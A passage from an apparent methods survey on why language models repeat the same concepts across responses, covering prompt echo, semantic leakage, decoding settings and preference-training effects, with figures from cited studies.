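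If a language model checks each response for each concept, the results also depend on the prompt given to that model. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models rate texts using an original prompt and four rewordings of it. One version had the models judge whether a response was "understandable", and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeated runs with an unchanged prompt and a temperature near zero had a kappa of 0.89. With reworded prompts, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, but the averages in its main results table come to 0.40. Either drop is much larger than the drop of 0.09 to 0.11 they give for human annotators with reworded instructions.

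Judgements can vary even without rewording, since the same prompt had a kappa of just 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Whether a text mentions trust may be easier to judge than the qualities in these tests. The models agreed most (0.69) on whether an answer was faithful to the evidence supplied, and least (0.26) on the overall quality of a reply in a conversation. It is sensible to run the check at a low temperature with several wordings and see whether the same concepts enter the core each time.

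### Broad concepts look universal

Merging concepts can create a core out of ideas that are individually far from universal. Suppose that honesty, loyalty and reliability each appear in 80% of responses, independently of each other. Each has a 1% chance of appearing in all 20 sampled responses. If the codebook merges honesty and loyalty, 96% of responses contain at least one of the two, and the merged concept has a 44% chance of appearing in all 20. Merging all three under "trust" raises that chance to 85%, even though the responses are the same.

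Splitting concepts has the reverse effect. If keeping secrets and keeping promises are separate entries, as the entailment test would require, the core can be empty even if a reader would find trust in every response.

Language models can make categories too broad or too narrow. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a human annotator produced 19 themes averaging 20.8 codes (short labels for passages) each, while the automated workflow produced 10 themes averaging 46.7. One suggested reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the workflow compared each new code with its existing themes, so it tended to enlarge those instead of starting new ones. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), by contrast, experts thought that some of a model's themes overlapped and recommended merging them. A researcher can check how much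 her result depends on the breadth of the categories by computing the core with both a finer and a coarser codebook.

She can also test whether the items in a category belong together. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When the four sentences came from the centre of their cluster, the model was right about 94% of the time, even if the intruder came from the nearest cluster. When the four were chosen at random from their cluster, accuracy fell to 77% with an intruder from a random cluster and 72% with one from the nearest.

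The lower figures matter more for a core, because an item at the edge of a cluster is counted in the incidence table just like one at the centre. Passing the test also does not show that a category is narrow enough. A cluster of "good qualities in a friend" would be easy to tell apart from one about holidays, but far too broad to be informative.

### Common themes that are not common

A language model that reads all the responses at once and lists what they share can also mistakenly report something as common when only one or two texts contain it. The most direct test would be to give the model texts chosen at random and see whether it still finds a theme. The closest evidence comes from a study of related texts. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to summarise what sets of two to ten news articles or conversations contained on a given subtopic,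 then asked for only the points that the documents shared. With the second request, the share of reported points that had no match in the reference list rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. The reference list now held only shared points, so a true statement from a single document counted as an error. This kind of error would put a false concept in a core.

Belem and colleagues also asked about subtopics that none of the documents discussed, and told the models to write "No insights found" if there was nothing to report. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time and GPT-4o up to 44%. The models generally became worse at declining as the number of documents increased. The researchers read more than 700 of the reported points themselves and found that many of the errors were generic statements, including paraphrases of the topic. A summary of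 responses about friendship could easily contain a line like "friends matter to each other". All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but they are a good reason to run the test.

A vivid example from one text can also displace what most of the texts contain. In *LLM-TA* (2025), an expert reviewed themes that a language model had drawn from interviews with parents of children with congenital heart disease. One theme was about the financial challenges of care, which the parents rarely mentioned. Another, about relief at getting a diagnosis after a health crisis, drew heavily on cases of cardiac arrest, while most parents whose children had been diagnosed by chance had become more anxious.

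Part of the problem may be that asking for shared concepts presupposes that there are some. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models series of five numbers and asked them to explain the regularity. When the series was random, the models said so only 12.8% of the time on average. When the prompt added that they could answer that the numbers were random, the average rose to 75.8%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 17% to 30%. Finding a rule in numbers is a different task from finding a theme in texts, but the remedy is easy to copy, so a request for shared concepts should state that there may be none.

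### Checking the extraction on known texts

In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, Miller and Alexander (2024) sorted 38,639 short Twitter biographies into ten clusters by several methods, and also made ten clusters by assigning the biographies at random. For each cluster, 39 human reviewers saw the ten most frequent words and 20 biographies, then named the cluster or wrote "None" if they couldn't. ChatGPT did the same task 39 times. The random clusters are needed because, as Miller and Alexander point out, people see patterns in noise, and a small sample from a random cluster can look coherent. A researcher can check her own summariser in the same way, by giving it sets of 20 responses drawn from unrelated prompts and counting how often it reports a common theme. This tests the summariser, whereas a shuffle test compares the observed overlap with the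 overlap in rearranged data.

The researcher can also use intruders to check the model's summary. If she adds two responses about car repair to the 20 about friendship and the model still reports that all 22 emphasise trust, she can't rely on its "all" to mean every response.

The usual check on a codebook is blind human coding. Two people mark the concepts in a sample of responses without knowing which model or prompt produced them, which concepts the researcher expects, or what the program found. The sample should include responses to other questions. Otherwise the coders will soon notice that the answer for "trust" is always yes, and their agreement will not show whether they can recognise a response that lacks it. *Position* (2025), a paper about analysing clinical transcripts with language models, proposes reporting several figures when comparing a model's themes with human ones, including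 the share of human themes that the model also found and the share of the model's themes that have no human counterpart.

Planted texts let a researcher measure the extractor's errors without relying on human coders as the standard. She writes some responses that contain a concept and others that come close but lack it, mixes them with the real ones, and counts the misses and false marks. But she would need many planted texts to validate a strict core, the set of concepts found in every response. If the extractor finds the concept in all 100 planted texts that contain it, the lower bound on its recall is 97%. At that recall, a concept present in all 50 responses of a sample would be found in all 50 only 22% of the time. Establishing a recall of 99.9% would take 2,995 planted texts without a miss.

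A researcher can usually settle the question faster by reading the relevant responses. If the program marks "trust" in 48 of 50 responses, she can read the other two to see whether it missed the concept there. She should also read the 48, because a full or nearly full count may be due to false marks, which occur in the responses people rarely think to check.

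## How does a prompt's wording put concepts into every answer?

The friendship researcher's prompts could put a concept into all 20 responses in three ways. The responses may repeat the word "support" from the prompts, the word may make related ideas (such as sitting with a friend in hospital) more likely, or the question may have few good answers.

She can test these explanations by changing the prompts. If she removes "support" and the concept becomes much rarer, the word was probably responsible. An idea that the word only made more likely should also become rarer, but she may not think to look for it because it doesn't resemble anything in the prompt. If the concept recurs because the question is narrow, it should still appear when she rewords the prompt without changing the question, and people who answer the question should mention it too.

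### Repeating the prompt's words

A prompt echo is a concept that appears in responses because the prompt contains that word or a close synonym. Wigler and Tsfasman estimate how common echoes are by calculating an echo rate for each question. This is the share of extracted concepts whose embeddings are within a cosine distance of 0.2 of the embedding of at least one term in the question. Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles, so the threshold should catch repeated words and close synonyms.

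Two prompts asked models about their own workings. The first gave seven human states as cue words (noticing, interest, effort, uncertainty, recognition, surprise and understanding) and asked for up to 25 processes in the model that play similar roles. The second asked only whether any of the model's processes or states might be analogous to "aspects of inner experience". The echo rate was 78.3% with the cue words and 4.4% without them. The signal-to-chance ratio, which compares the models' overlap with the overlap in shuffled data, rose from 1.10 with the cue words to 2.27 without them.

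The models therefore exceeded chance agreement by more when they had fewer words to repeat. But the ratio can be near 1 even when the lists have much in common, because if every model lists the same seven states, the shuffled lists will also overlap heavily. The result bears on the self-descriptions Berg and colleagues collected, where the instruction and the responses shared words about focus and attention. It shows how much of a model's account of itself can resemble the question's wording.

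The two questions differ in more than their cue words. The cued one is nearly three times as long, which gives a concept more terms to be close to. It asks for an answer in "functional and computational terms", and a response that complies may be counted as echoing those words rather than the seven states. It also asks directly for whatever functions like noticing, effort and recognition, so a model that organises its list around them is doing what it was asked. The pair shows that wording can change the echo rate greatly, but the seven words may not account for the whole difference.

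A core can contain concepts repeated from the prompt even when the echo rate is low. If every response lists 25 items and only one of them, the same one each time, repeats a concept from the prompt, the echo rate is about 4%, but that concept is in the strict core. The researcher should therefore check each core concept against the prompts separately.

An embedding threshold can also misclassify a legitimate answer as an echo, because it measures similarity rather than cause. One question in Infinity-Chat 100 asks for an explanation of sovereignty suitable for a teenager. A good explanation needs ideas such as independence and self-rule, which may be close enough to "sovereignty" to count as echoes. The threshold can also miss a real echo, because an item in CHOIR can be a whole sentence, and its embedding may be far from that of a prompt word it contains.

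### What happens when the cue is removed

To test whether a word in the prompt caused a concept to appear in the answers, a researcher has to remove the word. Wigler and Tsfasman did this for six of the Infinity-Chat questions, which asked for a metaphor about time, a note on overpopulation, an explanation of sovereignty, a pun about peanuts, a tip for managing a team and a meaning of life. They compared each original question with its reworded version. Echo fell in all six pairs, whether they counted single items or clusters. The overlap between models fell in three pairs and rose in three.

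If removing a cue word from the prompt lowers the agreement between models, they may have had little in common apart from what the prompt gave them. Agreement can rise instead if the cue had led each model to elaborate on it differently. Suppose a prompt containing "support" leads one model to answer "practical support, emotional support, trust" and another to answer "financial support, support in illness, trust". If the codebook keeps the four kinds of support separate, the lists share only their last item, and their rank-biased overlap, averaged over three depths, is 0.10. Without the word, the models might answer "trust, honesty, humour" and "trust, loyalty, honesty", which gives an overlap of 0.73. The cue had pushed their shared answer, "trust", from first place to last in both lists.

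The direction of the change can depend on the codebook. If the codebook merges all four kinds of support, both cued lists become "support, trust" and their overlap is 1. Removing the cue would then reduce the overlap to 0.73, although the responses are the same as before.

Six pairs are also too few to show whether agreement rises or falls more often. If rises and falls were equally likely, an even split would be the most likely result. Even when agreement rises, the concept that emerges may be a default or the only sensible answer, so it needs further testing before anyone attributes it to the model.

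Removing a cue from a prompt can also change the question slightly. For example, it is hard to remove the word "peanut" from a request for a peanut pun without asking for a different pun. A rewrite can also remove the suspicious word but leave the framing intact. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the task examples fixed and changed only the instructions. For example, they asked three small models to check a claim while prioritising either supporting or refuting evidence. They report measurable changes in both the models' judgements and their use of evidence. All four friendship prompts ask what holds a friendship together, so they would favour some concepts over others even without the word "support". A prompt about why friendships end might bring up betrayal or distance instead.

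### Influence without repetition

A prompt can also affect parts of a response that its content has no bearing on. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o wrote "school bus driver". When the prompt said that a man liked koalas, the response gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. The influence can even come from a meaning the prompt doesn't intend, such as the literal meaning of an idiom. In one example, a woman gets cold feet before speaking, and the model writes that she hurt her ankle the next day.

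To measure leakage, researchers gave each model a test prompt such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and a control prompt without the first sentence. They compared both completions with the word "koalas". A pair scores 1 if the test completion is closer in meaning to the word, 0 if the control completion is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs, and it should be 50% if there is no leakage.

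The study tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 109 prompts. Leak-Rates ranged from 61.2% to 85.5%, depending on the model and the similarity measure. As a check, two people who did not know the study's purpose compared completions from Llama 3 70B Instruct. Their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, slightly below the automatic scores of 71.2% to 77.3%. A Leak-Rate is not the share of responses that contain a leaked idea. If 40% of the pairs leaked and the rest split evenly, the rate would be 70%.

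Concepts also leaked from prompts into longer texts. A story about a child called Coral was set in a seaside town and featured crabs, dolphins and seashells, and a request for a recipe to cook in a blue pan produced blueberry pancakes. A researcher who named the friend Coral in all of her friendship prompts might find the sea in every response. She would probably notice that the sea was an artefact but miss one that fits the subject, such as loyalty leaking from the name Faith.

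One possible explanation for these leaks is that the model is building a profile of the person. Someone who loves yellow might enjoy driving a school bus, though the inference is weak. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this by giving the interest to one person and having the model complete a sentence about another, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The test used 246 concepts and nine models (eight small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Every model still had a Leak-Rate well above 50%, and four of the nine leaked more than when the interest and the sentence were about the same person.

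Chen and colleagues then asked models for the likely gender of an unnamed person who had encountered a gender-stereotyped concept without engaging with it, for example by walking past a shop rather than shopping there. Concepts associated with women raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the gendered concepts, encountering one had 73% of the effect of engaging with it. The control sentences did not match the test sentences perfectly, and even neutral concepts moved the underlying probabilities slightly toward female words.

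Leakage therefore does not require a connection between the concept and the person the question is about. The experiment does not rule out a milder explanation, that writers seldom put two unrelated sentences next to each other, so a model trained on their texts may treat the koalas as relevant to whatever comes next. Either way, a background detail shared by all the prompts in a family can affect every response, even if the question has nothing to do with it.

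Longer background texts can have the same effect. Wigler and Tsfasman repeated their questions, this time preceded by invented personality profiles of 10,000 to 30,000 characters. When two models received the same profile, they overlapped more than without one on 82 of the 100 questions. For the 13 widest questions, the mean overlap more than tripled, to 0.110. Part of the effect came from concepts close to the language of the profiles. But after Wigler and Tsfasman removed the closest ones, a classifier could still identify, 28% to 32% of the time, which of five profiles a model had received, compared with 20% by guessing, so the profiles seem to have changed more than the vocabulary.

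### Finding a word that never appears

A concept can influence a whole story even if the model is told to keep it out. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and told them to write short stories without mentioning it or hinting at it. A reader model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Unless stated otherwise, the reader was the same model that had written the stories. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

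No story contained the secret word, but the reader could often match the word to its story. The table shows the percentage of correct matches. The third column is for stories in which the models had to avoid every theme and image associated with the word.

| Writer | Stories, told not to reveal the word | Stories, told to avoid all associations | Short jokes, told not to reveal the word |
|---|---|---|---|
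| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 50.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

Some traces were obvious. With "lighthouse" as the secret word, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Other traces were too faint for the reader to name the word, but the reader could still use them to choose between two stories. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did, so the matches do not depend on a model recognising its own habits.

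Five of the seven models scored above chance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below it, which Holtzman and West interpret as leakage in reverse. The evidence for this is weaker, at least for GPT-5.4. Opus and DeepSeek matched 43% and 50% of its stories correctly, so they found little or no usable trace of the word.

An ordinary prompt doesn't tell the model to keep its words secret. When the models were given only "Your word is" followed by the word, four of the five tested scored 97% to 100% for leakage, and Opus scored 78%, the same as it did with the secrecy instruction. Moving the word from the system prompt (the background instructions that come before a user's message) into the user's message also increased leakage in all five models. The questions in a prompt family usually go in the user's message too.

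A reader model could detect the leakage because different stories had different secret words. When every prompt in a family contains the same word, that contrast is missing, and the word's effect looks like a habit of the model. The friendship researcher can recreate the contrast by collecting responses to prompts without "support" and having somebody try to tell the two sets apart. She should first remove "support" from all the responses, or the task will only measure whether the model repeats the word from the prompt.

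Short jokes were an exception, with scores between 46% and 55%, because several models produced the same few jokes whatever the secret word was. Opus produced the joke about why scientists don't trust atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and a joke about a library for the other four. Jokes of three or four paragraphs did leak for some models, with Sonnet at 72% and DeepSeek at 70%.

Responses can share a core even when no leakage is detectable. "Atoms" appears in 73% of the 15 pooled jokes by Opus, although no prompt mentioned atoms. The atoms joke is a default, and it hides the influence of the secret word because the model has so few alternatives. When the system prompt contained no secret word and said only that the model was a creative writer, Opus told the library joke all 15 times. Changing the system prompt made the atoms joke more common than the library joke, even though its content had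 nothing to do with the secret words. A test that compares one secret word with another cannot detect such a change.

### Why telling a model to avoid a concept is not a neutral control

Adding "do not mention support" to the prompts would be a poor control for testing the friendship researcher's core, and the third column of the table shows why. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid everything associated with the secret word, six of the seven scored significantly below 50%, because the stories had moved so far from the word that the reader kept choosing the other word. For "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and then drives at over ninety miles an hour.

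With up to 20 guesses per story, the readers found the exact word in 45 of 210 stories when the models had to keep it secret, but in only 2 of 210 when the models had to avoid its associations. The text still depended on the word, though. If the friendship researcher tells the model to avoid support, it may write more about independence or conflict because of that instruction, so she can't treat those responses as what the model would write if nobody had mentioned support.

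Stories that avoid a given word can still share another concept. Under this instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. The lighthouse may be the model's stock setting when it has to write about something unrelated to a given word, but someone who saw only the stories might take it for a general preference.

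Leaving the word out is safer than prohibiting it. Replacing it with another word is risky too, because the new word can also influence the answers. In another test, Holtzman and West told the models to focus on a second word as a distraction from the secret one. With Llama 4, matches for the secret word dropped to 51%, but matches for the second word reached 71%. So if the friendship researcher replaces "support" with "help", she may just exchange one cue for another. She could test whether a concept depends on any of these words by rewriting the prompt several times with different words, including some versions with no near-synonym.

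### Questions with few good answers

Some concepts recur because a competent response almost has to include them. For example, the question about taking a medicine for the first time, which Wigler and Tsfasman wrote themselves, does not contain the word "dose", but a list of 25 answers that left it out would be bad. The concept comes from the subject, so it would still appear however many times the question was reworded.

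Other prompts specify much of the answer's content. One Infinity-Chat question asks for a children's story in which a prince orders a magic sword from Amazon and slays a dragon. Any response that follows the instructions will contain the prince, the sword and the dragon. An echo measure would correctly flag all three, but removing them from the prompt would change the task.

Narrow questions can produce very strong agreement. The 24 narrowest Infinity-Chat questions had an average signal-to-chance ratio of 6.52, compared with 1.09 for the 13 widest. A researcher who looks for the strongest agreement will therefore tend to find questions that allow few answers, and those questions are the least informative about the model.

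Answers from people are a better test of whether a question is narrow than answers from several models. If the models all mention trust, the question may require it, or they may have learned the same habit from similar training texts. If nearly all the people who answer the friendship questions mention trust, a researcher learns little about a particular model from finding it in that model's responses. If only a few people mention it, the question does not force the answer, and the researcher has to look for another explanation.

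People respond to cues too, so a researcher should collect human answers to both the original prompts and versions with the cues removed. If she collects answers only to the originals, "support" might seem to be a natural part of any answer when people used it because they, like the model, had read it in the prompt.

### Labelling where a concept came from

Research on search engines offers a more systematic way to compare concepts with the prompt and with human answers. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) studied search queries that models write in place of real users. Each model reads a short description of someone's situation and writes what that person might search for. A realistic query should not depend on information the person would only find by searching. For example, a person worried about mad cow disease might search for its symptoms,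 but a model may write "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

They call their method concept provenance. It labels every concept in a query by checking possible sources in a fixed order:

1. The concept appears in the description that the model received.
2. At least 10% of the people who wrote queries from the same description used it.
3. Some people used it, but fewer than 10%.
4. It is too common or general to be informative.
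5. Nobody used it, but it is prominent in documents that answer the question.

Any remaining concepts stay unassigned. Ma and colleagues applied the labels to 77,004 queries from eight models on 100 topics. Of the non-generic concepts, 7.4% seemed to come from the answers, and these appeared in 97 topics. In this task, the topic explained about 67% of the variation in how often they occurred, while the choice of model explained less than 1%.

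The friendship researcher could adapt this to her core. "Support" gets the first label because it is in the prompts. "Trust" would probably get the second if she asked enough people the same questions. The most interesting concept would be one that is in every response but in neither the prompts nor any human answer, because neither an echo nor a narrow question would easily explain it. She still could not rule out leakage, since a leaked concept need not resemble anything in the prompt.

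The labels describe where a concept can be found, which may differ from where it came from. Because the method checks the prompt first, "support" gets the first label even if most people would have mentioned it without a cue. Only a prompt with the cue removed can show whether the word made a difference. The researcher should record every source that matches a concept and use the labels to decide which prompts to rewrite.

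Many of the automatic labels are also wrong. Three people checked 220 concepts that the program had labelled as coming from the answers. They judged that a typical user would have needed research to know 45.5% of them. Also counting concepts that people might know from personal experience raises the figure to 68.2%. Another 9.5% came from the description after all. The program missed "fistula treatment", for example, because the two words appeared separately in the description.

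Using language models as the judges would not solve this. Six models classed as common knowledge between 16% and 32% of the concepts that people had said required research. The models often agreed with one another (kappa up to 0.79) but agreed much less with the human judges (kappa 0.21 to 0.37). Ma and colleagues conclude that a model tends to treat the information it has as common knowledge. A model asked whether "trust" is an obvious thing to say about friendship may have the same bias, so the friendship researcher needs to ask people.

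## How do training and decoding make the same concepts recur?

Suppose the friendship researcher has removed "support" from her prompts and "trust" still appears in all 20 responses, although many people answer the same questions without mentioning trust. The concept may then be a default, since neither a cue in the prompt nor a narrow question explains the full count. Training determines how likely a default is, and the decoding settings can make a likely concept appear every time.

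### From a likely idea to a universal one

Suppose a single token decides which idea a response is about. The model gives idea A a probability of 0.80, B 0.08, C 0.05, and each of ten other ideas 0.007. The table shows how two decoding settings change these probabilities. Its last column gives the chance that A appears in every one of 20 independent responses.

| Settings | A | B | C | Ten others together | A in all 20 |
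|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no top-p limit | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Top-p 0.9 only | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.7 only | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B together reach only 0.88, short of the top-p limit of 0.9, so top-p keeps C as well and drops the other ten ideas. This raises A from 0.80 to 0.80/0.93, or 0.86. A temperature of 0.7, applied to the original probabilities, raises each one to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to 1. This takes A to 0.94 without excluding any idea. If the program then applies top-p, A passes 0.9 by itself and every other idea drops out, so A appears in every response, although the model gave other ideas a fifth of the probability.

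A small change in the settings can undo this. At a temperature of 0.8, A's probability is only 0.897, so top-p keeps B and the chance of a full count falls from 1 to about 0.33. The chance would also be about 0.33 if the program kept the temperature at 0.7 but applied top-p before temperature.

Collecting more responses would not reveal the problem, because even 10,000 responses sampled with both settings would all contain A. The 95% lower bound of 0.86 for a count of 20 out of 20 applies to the model and its settings together, and in this example the model's own probability of A is below 0.86.

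Real responses are less simple, since an idea may depend on several tokens and can enter a text at more than one point. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West measured the effect using a model they had trained to write metaphors about five topics. At a temperature of 1, the most common image for a topic appeared in an average of 30% of the metaphors with no top-p limit, 39% with top-p at 0.9 and 48% with top-p at 0.7. Raising the temperature to 1.2, with top-p at 0.9, lowered the average to 28%. The settings changed how often the most common image appeared, but it was a different image from the one under the standard settings in only one of 15 comparisons.

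### Why preference training may favour typical answers

A chat model is trained in several stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with suitable answers. Preference training then uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Some developers add reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers when a program can check them, as in mathematics.

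*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the repetition in chat models to the preference data. It cites psychological findings that people like what is familiar and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. An annotator comparing two equally good metaphors for time may choose the river because it is familiar, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. If many annotators do the same, the model learns to favour that metaphor.

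Researchers looked for a preference for typical text in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses in which both answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured each response's typicality by the average log-probability that a base model gave its tokens. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of this by 42% using one base model's probabilities and by 47% using another's.

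However, equally correct responses can differ in quality. A base model will assign low probability to a clumsy or badly organised answer, and annotators have good reason to rate it lower. Part of the measured bias may be a preference for good writing.

*Verbalized Sampling* also includes a broader check with five base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the higher probability to the preferred response in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because the pairs were not matched for correctness and one dataset's preferences came from GPT-4.

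Zhang and colleagues then work out what such a bias would do to a model. They write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the response does the task, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, α is the weight of typicality, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every response to the prompt. Preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

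π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so the trained model's probabilities for them are proportional to π_ref^γ. This is equivalent to a temperature of 1/γ applied to whole responses instead of single tokens, so a γ of 1.43 has the effect of a temperature of 0.7. If each idea in the worked example were a complete response, training alone would raise the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.94. The increase would still appear when sampling at a temperature of 1, because the sharpening is part of the trained model.

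The size of the effect is less clear. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with the two base models, but they used the average log-probability per token. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the average multiplied by the number of tokens. For a 100-token response, the same preference therefore corresponds to an α of only about 0.006. With β at 0.1, for example, γ would be about 1.06, which is hardly any sharpening. For a 20-token metaphor, it would be about 1.3. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than that it is the main cause of repeated answers.

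The formula also favours ideas that have a stock wording. Suppose two ideas each have half of the base model's probability, but the first has a single wording and the second is spread evenly over 50. With a γ of 2, the first gets 98% of the probability. "Time is a river" could become a default partly because people nearly always put it the same way.

If training has only made other answers less likely, a different prompt may bring them back. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses and their probabilities instead of one response. Averaged across models from 2025 or earlier, diversity scores (from 0 to 100) rose from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems. The probabilities may not have mattered much, since asking for five jokes without them gave 58.8. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Zhang and colleagues' technique did no better overall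 than asking for all the answers. A concept that appears in every response when the prompt asks for one answer may therefore be one of several when it asks for more.

### How much similarity comes earlier?

Fortier and colleagues argue that models learn their shared answers in pretraining and that later stages only bring them out. They sampled 50 responses to each Infinity-Chat question from successive versions of four open models in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families. The average cosine similarity between responses to the same question was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and was between 0.81 and 0.84 at the end of training. The ranking of questions by response similarity also changed little, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages.

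They describe the later increase as modest, which fits OLMo better than Tülu. In the smaller Tülu model, similarity rose from 0.71 to 0.81, so about a third of the remaining dissimilarity disappeared, nearly all of it during preference training. The comparison leaves out the base models because they cannot answer the bare questions coherently, so it cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning created the similarity or revealed it.

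Studies that include base models don't agree on a single stage of training where diversity is lost. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), the diversity of responses from OLMo 2 7B fell at every stage, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of a model, "Think" and "Instruct", that went through the same three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning left "Think" with 62% less diversity than the base model and "Instruct" with 38% less. The sharp drop for "Instruct" came in preference training. One suggested reason for the larger early loss in "Think" is that its training answers came from just two teacher models.

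Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that responses could be more varied than the texts the model was supposed to imitate, depending on the model and the data. Responses can also be similar without sharing a concept. The trained models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* still made logically distinct claims, according to a measure based on entailment.

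Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to find out whether supervised fine-tuning can create a favourite answer. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which involved the five test topics or the images they expected. The model still most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. The training examples had taught it the form of a metaphor but not which images to use for these topics, so these preferences probably came from pretraining.

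They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data, and sampled 100 metaphors per topic from the new model. They repeated this with images that had been more or less common to begin with:

- When the added metaphors used the most common image for each topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors.
- When they used the sixth most common image, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
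- When they used food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model did not adopt the image for any topic. It still wrote about a river in 48% of its metaphors for time.

The model did not learn the food metaphors, even though the chosen version had been trained on the full data 14 times. In a further test with only time as the subject, the model learned the implausible image once the data contained five to seven copies of the metaphor.

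Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared answer but not introduce one. Their last test supports a weaker conclusion, that fine-tuning needs far fewer examples to reinforce an existing favourite than to introduce a new one. Commercial training sets are orders of magnitude larger than theirs and could easily contain several near-copies of the same answer.

An example can also weaken a default without replacing it. The main experiments trained only a small set of added weights, but Fortier and colleagues repeated some of them with all the weights trainable. After the model was trained on a description of nostalgia as a cupcake, none of its metaphors used cupcakes, but the share that used photographs fell by 47 percentage points to 32%. This result comes from a single training run, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

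### A default without any fine-tuning

More direct evidence for pretraining comes from base models that had received no fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues had three of them complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is". The images varied widely, from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, Llama 3.1 used a river in 87% of its metaphors, OLMo 3 used a thief in 85%, and Qwen3 used a thief in 76%. For the other four topics, the most common image made up between 16% and 56% of the metaphors.

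The plain prompt probably exaggerates the contrast, because it produced messier text and the program that picked out the image sometimes could not identify one. But the responses' embeddings, which do not depend on that program, were also most similar with the assistant-style opening.

The opening words could also make a base model imitate existing chatbots. Recent pretraining data may include answers that chatbots wrote, and such an answer would begin with words like "Sure! Happy to help." A base model might have learned from these answers that assistants compare time to a river. Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more text of this kind, but they did not examine the pretraining data. If this explanation is right, the default was present before this model's fine-tuning but may have come from the fine-tuning of earlier models.

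The context also influenced which default appeared. When three well-known metaphors preceded the request, the river's share was 82%. With three less conventional examples, it was 27%, and most of the rest was spread over 26 other images. Examples about nature led to more images such as mist, seeds and fog. With the assistant-style opening, Llama 3.1's most common image matched that of its fine-tuned version for only two of the five topics, time and doubt. For nostalgia, the base model produced a time machine more often than a photograph. A base model therefore seems to contain several defaults for a topic, and the prompt and later training affect which one dominates.

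All of this evidence comes from metaphors about five topics, and the fine-tuning experiments used a single base model with 8 billion parameters. The results are compatible with typicality bias, because a model sharpened by preference training would also repeat concepts that were already common in the base model. Researchers still disagree about how much each stage adds.

### What the chat template contributes

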